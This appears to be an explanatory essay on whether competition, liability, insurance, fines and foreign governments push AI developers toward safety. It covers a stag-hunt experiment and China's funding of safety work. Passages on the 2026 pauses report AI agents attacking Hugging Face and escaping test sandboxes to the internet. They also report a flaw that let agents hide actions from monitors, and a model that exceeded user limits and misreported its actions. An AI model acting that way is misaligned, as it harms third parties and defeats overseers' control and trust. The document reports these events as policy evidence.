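If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is a 10% risk of catastrophe. Above it, each side prefers to stop as long as the other stops. But if the other builds, joining the race is still better than losing it. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all cooperate. It has two stable outcomes, one in which everybody races and one in which nobody does. According to the post, Amodei and Musk have both put the risk at 10% or more.

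An agreement can hold in a stag hunt without penalties, but only if each side trusts the other to comply. With the same ninefold ratio and a 15% risk, a side should keep the agreement only if it thinks the other is at least 63% likely to keep it. This trust is harder to establish with more parties. If a company has four rivals and each has a 90% chance of complying, the chance that all four comply is only 66%.

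A commenter objected that some leaders may value winning far more than the example assumes, for instance because they expect advanced AI to save them from dying of old age. If they consider winning as good as catastrophe is bad, the threshold rises to 50%, and the race is a prisoner's dilemma at any risk of catastrophe below that. The dispute is partly about what leaders want, which can't be determined through game theory.

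### An experiment with 338 players

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in such a race. They recruited 338 participants online, paired them, and told each to play a company developing a technology. In every round, both players chose at the same time between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players split the prize.

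Players who won or tied the race could lose everything they had earned in it to a setback, which was more likely the more often they had chosen the unsafe option. A player who had always chosen it faced a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of a setback, depending on the group, and one who had chosen it half the time faced half that chance. The setback never hurt anyone else.

Before the experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main predictions. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and expected people's general attitude toward risk to predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction. Unsafe play was almost equally common at 60% and 90%.

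The higher risk may have made so little difference because a single unsafe move can decide who gets the whole prize. In a race of nine rounds, the average length, two players who always choose safety tie and earn 59 points each. If one of them makes a single unsafe move, she wins by half a step. Even in the 90% group, that move brings only a 10% chance of a setback, so she can expect about 99 points.

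After the predictions failed, the researchers looked for other patterns. Players were more likely to choose the unsafe option if their opponent had just done so. If a player had just played safely and was level with the opponent, an unsafe move by the opponent multiplied the odds of an unsafe reply by 1.8 to 1.9, which would raise a 50% chance to about 65%. The association held in every version of the analysis that included the opponent's last move.

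The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just played safely, each step a player was ahead cut their odds of making an unsafe choice by about a quarter, but this effect was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. When a player's last move had been unsafe and their opponent's had been safe, players who were ahead played unsafely slightly more often. Players who fell behind took more risks on average, but their recent moves also mattered.

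Fernández Domingos and Han also simulated players with four simple strategies: always play safe, always play unsafe, start safe and then copy the opponent, or start unsafe and then copy the opponent. Always playing unsafe did best when the maximum risk was 10%, and starting safe and then copying did best when it was 90%. The simulation reproduced the broad pattern in the data, though it fitted best when the simulated players only weakly favoured the more profitable strategies.

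The experiment doesn't show that competition made anyone less safe, because every participant had a rival and there was no comparison group that developed the technology alone. It is more useful for understanding how unsafe behaviour spreads once a race has begun. But the players' earlier choices may have influenced both sides' later ones, so the association may overstate the effect of one move.

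Companies differ from these players in ways that could make them take more risk or less. A developer doesn't bear most of the harm from a catastrophe, so it may take more risk than someone whose own earnings are at stake. But companies can also negotiate with rivals, lose customers and face regulators. The players saw each other's choices after every round, whereas a developer will probably see only a rival's new model and have to guess whether the rival cut its testing short.

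### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic's first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, required it to pause training if its models' capabilities grew faster than it could put the necessary safeguards in place, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Anthropic dropped that promise in February 2026. It blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* adds that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

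Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic therefore separates the measures it will take regardless of what rivals do from those it thinks the whole industry should take. It says of the industry-wide measures that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally", but promises to stay in line with them where it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

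Anthropic also concedes in the policy that this situation "has not yet arisen". It gave up the promise before a rival had forced it to choose, because it expected competition to make the promise harmful. This is good evidence that competition weakens promises, but poorer evidence about spending, since GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that Anthropic didn't lower any safeguard it already had. The company did turn one demanding standard for protecting its models from theft into a recommendation for the industry.

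Holden Karnofsky, who pushed for the change at Anthropic, defends it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He argues that earlier versions had always allowed the company to revise key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones, though he accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that the commitments were binding. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outside observers still think Anthropic broke its promise. If Karnofsky is right, the old promise was a poor test of whether a careful company can slow its rivals down, because rivals had little reason to respond to a pledge that Anthropic could withdraw and had never had to carry out.

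OpenAI reserved a similar right in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities. It said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, as long as this did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

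Such clauses resemble the copying strategies in the experiment. If two companies each allow themselves to relax their safeguards when the other does, a lapse by one can lead to a lapse by the other. Copying can also raise standards. Anthropic has promised to match a competitor's safeguards if they work better than its own and cost about the same. This would spread cheap improvements, but a company could decline to copy expensive ones.

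### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI's conduct after its models attacked Hugging Face in July is the strongest evidence that a company can slow down despite competition. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company first halted research jobs in which frontier models could run code or use tools with internet access. For two weeks, it then paused reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful actions during training, on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold when it published this account on 18 August. OpenAI wrote that the new security measures had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that smaller training runs continued.

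OpenAI also began ongoing monitoring of all reinforcement learning and testing in which its stronger models use tools. It estimated that this takes about 20% as much computing power as the monitored work. If that work used 30% of a developer's research compute, monitoring would take another 6%, equal to the entire share that Anthropic reported for safety research. A company guided only by competition would not have committed that much computing power to monitoring before its rivals did.

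But according to the same document, OpenAI had monitored only part of this work before the attack, mainly the training runs and internal uses it considered most dangerous. It widened the monitoring afterwards. Race models predict that developers will take too few precautions before a disaster, and they are compatible with a company spending heavily after a failure has embarrassed it and exposed it to legal trouble. OpenAI's earlier choice fits that prediction, although the company may simply have misjudged the risk.

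A second pause began on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems, and some reached the live internet through flaws the company hadn't known about. It fixed those flaws and resumed training on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The resumed training had no internet access. Two outside safety groups, METR and Redwood Research, had found other weaknesses in an earlier review, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*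 (2026).

During the second pause, OpenAI also withdrew a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, shortly before its planned release (Hale, 2026, *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*). The model wasn't good enough at staying within the limits users had set or at telling them what it had done. These are safety problems that a paying customer would also notice. At launch, OpenAI had advertised the previous version as its "most aligned model" (*GPT-6 Astra*). In OpenAI's own test, that version never went beyond its authorised target, whereas an older model without its usual safeguards did so 48% of the time. Because OpenAI had marketed that version on its obedience, it had a commercial reason not to release a less obedient successor.

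The delay was short. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, days before Anthropic was due to list its shares, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that Astra beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on a test of professional work at a twentieth of the cost. Astra was also the first model OpenAI had released to the public with a "high" rating for its ability to speed up AI development. OpenAI responded to the rating with wider monitoring and stricter filters on dangerous requests.

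OpenAI delayed one update by about seven weeks while it continued to sell the previous version. The two training pauses lasted 25 days in total, about a seventh of the six months in which a new model earns most of Anthropic's revenue. These delays had real costs, and they show that developers can stop despite competition. They don't show how long OpenAI would have waited if Anthropic had not been close behind, or whether it could have afforded a year-long pause.

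### Evidence that would settle the question

Regular figures on how developers divide their computing power would help most, especially from companies other than Anthropic. Researchers could then check whether a developer devotes a smaller share to safety, or less time to testing a model, after a rival releases something unexpectedly good. If the safety share averaged 6% and varied by about one percentage point from week to week, detecting a fall of half a point would take roughly 63 weeks of figures before the release and 63 after. Five developers together could provide the same amount of data in about 13 weeks on each side, but rivals now release models so often that periods without a release are hard to find.

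If competition holds down safety spending, Anthropic should have had slightly more room for it during the pauses at OpenAI, its main rival. Anthropic's computing logs for late September would show whether the share of computing used for safety rose. But 11 days is a short time in which to change research plans, and Anthropic may not have known how long the pause would last.

If a developer ever used one of the clauses about rivals to relax a specific safeguard, and named the competitor's release that prompted it, that would be much stronger evidence that competition weakens safety than a rewritten policy is. Outsiders would still have to check whether the company had wanted to drop the safeguard anyway, perhaps because customers disliked it.

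The comparison missing from the laboratory evidence would be the easiest to make. Fernández Domingos and Han could repeat their experiment with some players developing alone and others facing one or four rivals. They could also make each setback take money from bystanders as well as from the player who caused it.

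## Do liability, insurance and fines make developers pay for harm?

If developers had to pay for the harm they do to bystanders, they would have a reason to be careful whatever their rivals did. Liability law lets victims sue for their losses. Insurance can turn a small chance of an enormous claim into a yearly premium, which falls if the developer becomes more careful. Regulators can fine a developer for breaking a safety rule even if nobody has been hurt yet. So far these measures seem to have cost developers little, and they work worst for the largest disasters.

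### Disasters larger than the company

Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in harm. The expected harm is $10 billion, so society would gain from any measure that removed the risk for less than that. But a developer worth $100 billion can't lose more than $100 billion. Its expected loss is at most $1 billion, a tenth of the expected harm, so it would refuse to pay $2 billion to remove the risk. Lawyers call such a company *judgment-proof*, because a court can order it to pay more than it has but can't collect the excess.

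Liability also gives a company no reason to limit a disaster that would bankrupt it anyway. The developer in the example would lose the same $100 billion whether the harm came to $200 billion or $1 trillion, so it would gain nothing from an emergency plan that kept the damage to the lower figure.

The largest developers are now worth far more than $100 billion. Anthropic held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September 2026 and raised $107.3 billion when it listed its shares in November, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Together, these sums would cover about 24% of a $1 trillion loss. But Anthropic also has $69.8 billion in payments for purchases and leases due within 12 months, so its suppliers would be competing for the same money as people claiming damages.

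Anthropic's shares were worth about $1.1 trillion in total at the offer price. Its shareholders had roughly as much to lose as the victims in the example, which could make the company careful. The victims would probably recover much less, because the share price depends on future profits and would collapse after a disaster. Growth has made the biggest developers better able to pay damages, but $1.1 trillion is only 11% of a $10 trillion loss. A start-up that publishes a dangerous open-weight model has far less to lose.

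### Damages for near misses

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, wants courts to make AI developers pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens. His paper, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, starts from the problem that most of the expected harm from AI would come from disasters too large for anyone to compensate. He proposes that when a smaller accident shows that a developer also risked a catastrophe, the court should add punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's actual loss.

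Suppose releasing a model brings a 5% chance of a near miss that does $20 million of harm and a one in 10,000 chance of a catastrophe that does $1 trillion of harm. The expected cost of the catastrophe is $100 million. To make the developer face that cost, a court would have to award $2 billion in punitive damages after a near miss, since 5% of $2 billion is $100 million. Most frontier developers could pay $2 billion, but none could pay $1 trillion in cash.

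American courts could hardly award that much today. The Supreme Court has indicated that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the victim's loss. Punitive damages of nine times the loss would be $180 million, and the developer's expected cost would be $9 million instead of $100 million. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, warns that Weil's proposal might violate the constitutional right to due process and would require a major change across tort law, the law of compensation for injuries.

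Trout also doubts that such awards would make clear to developers what to fix. A jury would have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe that didn't happen. If it chose one in 100,000 instead of one in 10,000, the award in the example would fall from $2 billion to $200 million, and the evidence from the accident might not show which estimate was better.

A developer could also try to prevent near misses without preventing catastrophes. In the example, a software patch that stopped only the near misses would save the developer about $101 million in expected damages while leaving the catastrophe just as likely. Weil accepts this objection in a discussion of his post *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, and replies that the award should depend heavily on how much preventing that kind of accident would also reduce the catastrophic risk. This is a sensible correction,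 but the jury would then have to estimate a second quantity that nobody can measure.

Weil's other main proposal, *strict liability*, is easier to apply. Developers would pay for harm even if they had been careful. He argues in the same post that American law usually requires victims to prove that the developer was negligent, meaning it failed to take reasonable care. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* compares frontier AI with blasting dynamite or keeping a tiger, for which the law already imposes strict liability because these activities are unusual and remain dangerous despite precautions. He has since added a requirement that developers carry more insurance as their models' dangerous capabilities grow, according to Harvard College's notice of a talk he gave in February 2026.

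Other lawyers and policy writers want liability to play a smaller part. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) responds to three critics who consider liability mainly a stopgap until governments write proper safety regulations. Dean Ball thinks liability suits accidents with products such as consumer robots and self-driving cars, but his *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that it is weakest as a way to govern how companies develop frontier models.

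### Proving who caused the harm

Under strict liability, victims would still have to prove that a developer's model caused their loss. This is easiest when people read the model's output and act on it. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, is seeking more than $110 million from Google because an AI summary in Google's search results included a false claim that the state's attorney general had sued the company. Wolf River claims it lost $25 million in sales in 2024 as customers cancelled, according to *The coverage gap* in the newsletter aicentral. The company can identify both the false statement and who published it.

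A hospital whose attacker may have used AI has much weaker evidence. Civil courts usually ask whether the defendant more likely than not caused the loss. Suppose criminals would break into 100 hospitals without a certain model and 125 with it. The model causes 25 of the break-ins, but if nobody can tell which ones, each hospital can show only a 20% chance that the model made the difference. All 125 claims fail, so the developer pays nothing.

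The same rule can make a developer pay too much. If the model raised the number of break-ins to 250, each hospital could show a 60% chance that the model caused its break-in, and the developer might have to compensate all of them, including the 100 that criminals would have attacked anyway. A court could avoid both errors by awarding each hospital a share of its loss equal to that probability, but courts rarely do this. As long as AI only modestly increases a common crime, its developer will more likely pay nothing.

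Two legal points favour victims. In California, defendants can't escape liability by arguing that the AI acted on its own, as Lotz (2026) notes in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*. The federal law that largely protects social media companies from claims over their users' posts may protect AI developers less, because their models help create the content. But neither helps a victim who can't trace the harm to a particular model.

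### When insurance reduces harm

Insurance could help with the judgment-proof problem by making a developer pay for a disaster in advance. In the earlier example, a developer worth $100 billion has a model with a 1% chance each year of causing $1 trillion in harm. A policy that covered the whole loss would cost at least $10 billion a year. Suppose a $3 billion safeguard would halve the risk. An uninsured developer would refuse it, because the safeguard would lower the developer's expected loss by only $500 million. An insured developer would buy it if doing so cut its premium by $5 billion.

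The developer would never buy this policy voluntarily, since it would pay $10 billion to avoid an expected loss of $1 billion, so a government would have to require it. The insurer would also have to check that the safeguard worked. If the insurer charged $10 billion whether or not it worked, the developer would have even less reason to be careful than without insurance, because the insurer would now pay for the harm. Economists call this loss of caution *moral hazard*.

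*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) sets out when insurers' efforts to make their customers careful outweigh moral hazard. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has an interest in the answer, though he says it did not fund the research. He argues that insurance can reduce harm only where something already makes companies too careless, such as limited assets, competition or overconfidence. Insurers must also be able to judge the risk and reward better conduct, for example by inspecting companies, adjusting premiums or refusing cover.

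Trout expects insurance to help least when a product harms the people who bought it, because customers already put pressure on the seller. He thinks it could help most with rare disasters that harm people who didn't buy the product. His AI example is a model that escapes during testing, copies itself to other computers and commits several major cybercrimes. His paper appeared in December 2025, seven months before OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face.

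Evidence from other industries gives this argument some support. Trout cites studies that found companies took less care to avoid environmental damage when they could not pay for it, and a drilling study that found better results once companies had to carry insurance. Car insurers also jointly funded an institute that develops safety technology and rates how well cars protect people in crashes. They could do this because a few large insurers benefited from every accident it prevented, while any one driver would have gained little.

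For frontier AI, Trout recommends compulsory insurance that covers only catastrophes, from a single specialised insurer. Ideally this would be a *mutual*, an insurer owned by the companies it covers. If several developers shared the cost of a disaster, each would want the others to be careful. He would forbid developers to use an insurer they owned individually, since that only moves money between a company's own accounts. The insurer could also fund shared research. In the earlier example of five developers that could all copy a $20 million safeguard, an insurer liable for all the harm would save $250 million by paying for it.

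Trout doesn't estimate how much harm his proposal would prevent. He also lists ways insurers have failed in other industries, including underpricing policies to win customers and helping customers avoid liability through box-ticking exercises. A single insurer would not have to compete on price, but it would still have to price the risk of a disaster with no precedent. Trout also acknowledges that insurance does little about people who intend to do harm.

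Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposes to follow the precedent governments set with nuclear power by making AI developers strictly liable for certain catastrophes, up to a fixed limit. Other companies in the supply chain would be protected from claims. The limit would make the risk insurable. Even without it, bankruptcy would excuse developers from the largest losses. In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, he suggests that the government could cover losses that private insurers can't and charge developers according to their risk. If the government could price the risk accurately, these charges would give developers a clearer signal than punitive damages.

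### What insurers offered in 2025 and 2026

The cover that developers can buy is tiny compared with the amounts in these proposals. Munich Re, which insures other insurers, offers a policy that pays up to $50 million for errors by AI models, according to *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times. That limit is 0.005% of a $1 trillion loss. The head of Testudo, a British AI insurer, said that the biggest AI companies would buy billions of dollars of cover but that "it just doesn't exist on planet Earth". Anthropic warned in its prospectus that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe caused by AI, according to CBS News.

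Insurers worry most about one failure that produces many claims at once. An executive at the insurance broker Aon said that the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at a single company. But thousands of businesses use the same few models, and if a faulty update cost 10,000 of them $5 million each, the total would be $50 billion. Insurers normally use the premiums of customers who have no accident to pay those who do, which works poorly when all of them have the same accident.

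Several insurers have therefore prepared to exclude AI from standard corporate policies. AIG, WR Berkley and Great American asked American regulators for permission to do so, though AIG said it had no plans to use the exclusion immediately. In January 2026, an organisation that writes standard insurance contracts released optional exclusions for generative AI. One removes cover for bodily injury, property damage and harm from advertising, while another removes cover only for harm from advertising and certain personal injuries, such as defamation, according to National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave*. By mid-2026, insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*.

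A filing only gives an insurer the option to exclude AI. Aon estimates that more than 90% of the AI risk that insurers now carry falls under ordinary policies that don't mention AI. The broker Marsh has told insurers that exclusions would be a "backward step" and that it will advise clients to look for another insurer if theirs imposes them.

Cyber insurers now often promise explicitly to cover attacks that involve AI. But Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) warns that a customer with $5 million of cover might receive only $500,000 for an AI claim. A policy may also pay nothing if the customer's own AI agent does the damage with a valid password, because no intruder was involved. Some new AI policies exclude systems that the customer can't explain, which could rule out most large language models.

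Even a small policy can make a developer more careful if the insurer tests the developer's model before agreeing to cover it. Some insurers already simulate how often a model will make mistakes, and they could refuse cover or demand repairs. David Sacks, a venture capitalist on a White House AI task force, suggested that insurers could also strengthen the voluntary federal accord. If a company's internal safety team had reported a problem, an insurer might use that report to deny the directors protection from personal liability. This risk would give directors a reason to fix reported problems, but also to discourage staff from putting them in writing.

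### Fines and audits

A regulator can fine a developer for skipping a safety test without having to identify an injured victim or prove that the model caused a loss. Under the European Union's AI Act, the maximum fine for a developer of general-purpose models is 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $60 billion in turnover, that is $1.8 billion, or about 11 days of sales.

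Whether the fine deters the company depends on how much it gains by breaking the rule and how likely it is to pay. Suppose it skips required tests and launches a model a month early. If this raises that month's sales by 10%, or $500 million, and half of that is profit, the company gains $250 million. The maximum fine would be about seven times that gain, but the company would still profit on average if its chance of having to pay were below 14%. If the early launch brought in $1 billion of profit by winning lasting customers, that threshold would rise to 56%.

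Rapid growth weakens the EU's fine further, because the limit depends on the previous year's turnover. Anthropic's revenue in 2025 was $4.6 billion, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by Mowshowitz, so a fine in 2026 could not exceed about $138 million. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in $16.96 billion, which equals the maximum fine about every 18 hours. The EU can also restrict a model's sale, which might worry a developer more than the fine.

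American state laws have much smaller penalties. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties, with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

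A company with $60 billion in annual turnover takes in $1 million in about nine minutes, so these penalties can't make it pay for a serious accident, and they weren't designed to. The laws mainly punish developers for hiding information or breaking their own published rules. The laws may have a greater effect through lawsuits and lost customers, since courts and buyers can use a published framework to see what the developer promised to do.

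Illinois goes further by requiring outside audits, which can make fines a stronger deterrent because violations are harder to hide. If auditors raised the chance of detection from 10% to 50%, the expected cost of a $1.8 billion fine would rise from $180 million to $900 million, more than enough to deter the one-month early launch in the example. The expected cost of a $1 million penalty would rise only from $100,000 to $500,000. Where penalties are this small, an audit probably matters more as evidence, since a report showing that managers knew about a flaw and ignored it could help a victim prove negligence.

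### What followed the 2026 incidents

Hugging Face chose not to sue OpenAI after OpenAI's agents attacked it in July 2026. The attack should have been an easy case for liability law, because the victim was a known company and OpenAI had acknowledged what its agents did. Instead of suing, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for $100 million of computing power to develop better cyber defences, according to the Russian-language article *Hugging Face потребовала от OpenAI $100 млн после инцидента с ИИ-атакой* (2026).

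Delangue told CNN that cooperation mattered more than conflict, and that a company with about 200 employees had neither the resources nor the desire for a long legal fight with the largest AI developers. He described the talks with OpenAI as good but didn't say whether it had agreed to his request. A victim in the same industry may also need the developer's goodwill, and liability law can't deter much if the people with the best claims prefer not to sue.

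In September, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a public interest group, sued OpenAI instead, asking a California court to stop the company from knowingly allowing its systems to enter other people's computers without permission. The group argues that the attack forced it to divert staff and money from other work, but it wants a court order, not compensation for Hugging Face. OpenAI said the suit was without merit (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*).

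In November, four nonprofits asked a San Francisco court to stop OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division from developing new AI models. Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* reports that the nonprofits, too, rely on California's unfair competition law and claim they had to divert resources. Such an order would cost the companies far more than any fine described here, but the plaintiffs would have to persuade a judge to halt much of an industry over harm that has mostly not happened yet.

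State governments have also brought cases. Florida sued OpenAI in June, before the attack, over harm to ChatGPT's users, and asked in September for a ban on new models without outside oversight. OpenAI responded that it had paused training its most capable models, but the pause began eight days before the request, so the request can't have caused it. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reports that the request was still pending in November. Eight more states sued OpenAI in October, alleging that ChatGPT had coached users to harm themselves or others. They want financial penalties and an order against self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure that those models share human values.

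The table compares the sums above with Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of about $184 million a day. The comparison is only meant to show scale, since several of the claims concern other companies.

| Payment or limit | Amount | Time Anthropic took to earn it | Source for the amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum California penalty for one violation | $1 million | 8 minutes | California law |
| Maximum New York penalty for a repeat violation | $3 million | 23 minutes | New York law |
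| Munich Re's limit for errors by AI models | $50 million | 7 hours | Hindustan Times |
| Computing power requested by Hugging Face | $100 million | 13 hours | iXBT |
| Damages sought by Wolf River Electric | $110 million | 14 hours | aicentral |
| Maximum EU fine for Anthropic in 2026 | $138 million | 18 hours | EU law, Mowshowitz |
| Maximum EU fine for a company with $60 billion in turnover | $1.8 billion | 10 days | EU law |

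These sums are harder to pay than a comparison with revenue suggests, because most revenue goes on costs. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the same quarter, and a $100 million bill would have increased that loss by 18%. A manager would notice such a bill, but it would be unlikely to change a plan to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on computing.

OpenAI's decisions to pause training and expand monitoring after the attack probably cost it more than the legal consequences did. Fear of lawsuits and new regulation may have contributed to those decisions, so liability can affect developers beyond the payments that courts order. OpenAI evidently didn't lose enough customers over the attack to stop it gaining on Anthropic that quarter.

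### Measuring the share that developers pay

The most useful figure would be the share of the harm from AI accidents that developers end up paying for. The example of the $20 million safeguard assumed a share of 5%, which would mean that developers paid $50 million if accidents did $1 billion of harm in a year. To measure the share, researchers would have to count the losses of people who never sue or never learn that AI was involved. They should also report each kind of harm separately, because developers might pay almost all the cost of a false statement and almost none of the cost of an epidemic.

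Insurers could provide evidence sooner by quoting premiums for the same model with and without a particular safeguard. The difference would show whether the safeguard lowers the cost of insurance and by how much. Researchers could also compare developers just above and just below $500 million in annual revenue, the threshold for California's heavier duties, although few companies are likely to be near it.

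The eight states' lawsuits are the most likely of the current cases to set an amount that a developer must pay, since they ask for penalties as well as restrictions. Even a large award would not settle how courts would treat an attack on a third party, because those cases concern ChatGPT's users. Hugging Face could have tested that question in court, but if it settles privately with OpenAI, the public might never learn what the attack cost or who paid.

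## Do foreign governments push towards capability or safety?

Most frontier developers are American, so a foreign government that wants them to do more safety work has to influence companies it doesn't control. Foreign governments, most importantly China's, affect these developers through five channels (rivalry, money, rules, shared research and hostile use), sometimes without trying to. An American developer may hurry because China is catching up, or grow faster because a Gulf state helped pay for its chips. It may test a model more carefully because the European Union requires it, or because a British institute has published a better test. It may also tighten its safeguards if foreign hackers misuse the model. These influences can push in different directions, even when they come from the same country.

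### Why independent safety work in China has almost no money

The main obstacle to AI safety work in China is a lack of money, according to ChinaTalk. A Chinese graduate who worries about AI can take an underfunded doctorate or compete for a handful of jobs, while a graduate with the same worry in London or San Francisco can find a well-paid career. ChinaTalk also finds some evidence for the common beliefs that Chinese people don't worry much about AI and that China's leaders have recently become converts to AI safety.

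Chinese law makes it hard for donors to change this. The 2016 Charity Law gave charities a clearer legal status and tax incentives, but it also required them to register, disclose their finances and work under the leadership of the Communist Party. The government wanted private money to go to schools, hospitals and poor families, not to organisations with political agendas of their own.

Foreign funders face a separate barrier. Under the Overseas NGO Law, also from 2016, a foreign nonprofit must register an office in China or work through an approved Chinese partner, and the public security authorities oversee the system. Shawn Shieh, a researcher at the British charity ODI, found that many Chinese nonprofits had received 80 to 90% of their funding from abroad before the law, but within a few years were getting that share from Chinese sources. An American foundation therefore can't build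 up Chinese safety research just by sending money.

China has rich people who could pay for it. Forbes counts 539 Chinese billionaires worth a total of $2.2 trillion, against 989 American ones worth $8.4 trillion, about four times as much. But Chinese charities received only about $21 billion in 2023, while American charities received $557 billion, about 27 times as much.

Individuals account for most of the gap. Companies supplied 77% of Chinese donations and 7% of American ones, so American companies gave only about 2.4 times as much as Chinese companies. Individuals supplied 22% of donations in China and 67% in the United States, so American individuals gave about 80 times as much as Chinese individuals. This matters for AI safety because a wealthy individual can choose to support an unfamiliar cause, whereas a company that depends on the government's goodwill will probably choose a familiar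 one. Health and education together received 62% of Chinese donations in 2023.

Chinese donors would contribute little even if they cared about AI safety as much as Western donors do. ChinaTalk estimates that Western philanthropists spend $250 million to $600 million a year on AI safety. If all that money were American, it would be between 0.04% and 0.11% of American giving. The same share of Chinese giving would be between $9 million and $23 million. The small size of Chinese philanthropy is therefore enough to explain much of the funding gap without assuming that Chinese people worry less about AI safety. The restrictions on what donors may support probably reduce the sum further.

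### What the Chinese state pays for

The largest organisations that do AI safety work in China belong to the state or depend on its support, and none of them works mainly on safety. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence also trains models to be more capable. CAICT, a government think tank, studies telecommunications and industry as well as AI. Shanghai AI Lab comes closest to specialising in safety, with a safety programme and about a tenth of the papers in a database of Chinese research on frontier safety, but it also develops its own family of models.

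The state supports institutions that work on both safety and capability, so it could quickly move money from one to the other. Outsiders would struggle to notice, because a laboratory's total budget doesn't show how much goes to safety. The same problem makes American developers' safety spending hard to measure.

China's counterpart to the British and American testing institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), began in February 2025 as a network of people who already worked at universities, laboratories and think tanks. According to ChinaTalk, it had no staff or budget of its own. Carnegie Endowment (2025) still considers it promising, because it gives more influence to experts who seem genuinely worried about catastrophic risks and who may be influencing Xi Jinping, China's leader.

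State funding also affects which ideas researchers can pursue. A young American can join a small nonprofit and spend years on a question that neither the government nor AI developers consider important. ChinaTalk argues that this is much harder in China, where safety work happens in hierarchical institutions that favour established experts. Alignment research began with people who worried about problems that most officials would have dismissed as science fiction, so a system that funds only recognised problems may miss new ones.

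### Companies that sell compliance

Chinese companies pay for safety mainly because they can't launch without it. Before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion, a company must file it with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety* reports more than 6,000 filings, including 67 from Alibaba. An applicant must submit a safety report of over 100 pages and a list of at least 10,000 blocked terms. The model must also give acceptable answers to a large set of sensitive questions without refusing too many ordinary ones.

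This requirement has created a market for "safety as a service". Vendors on the shopping site Taobao offer to prepare the paperwork for 15,000 to 80,000 yuan (roughly $2,000 to $11,000). The review takes two to five months, and a rejected company may wait up to a year before it can launch. The delay will probably cost a start-up more than the vendor's fee. Some companies can recover the fee, because many Chinese cities require a successful filing for research grants or cheap computing power. These subsidies reward companies for going through a safety review, but also help them build more capable products.

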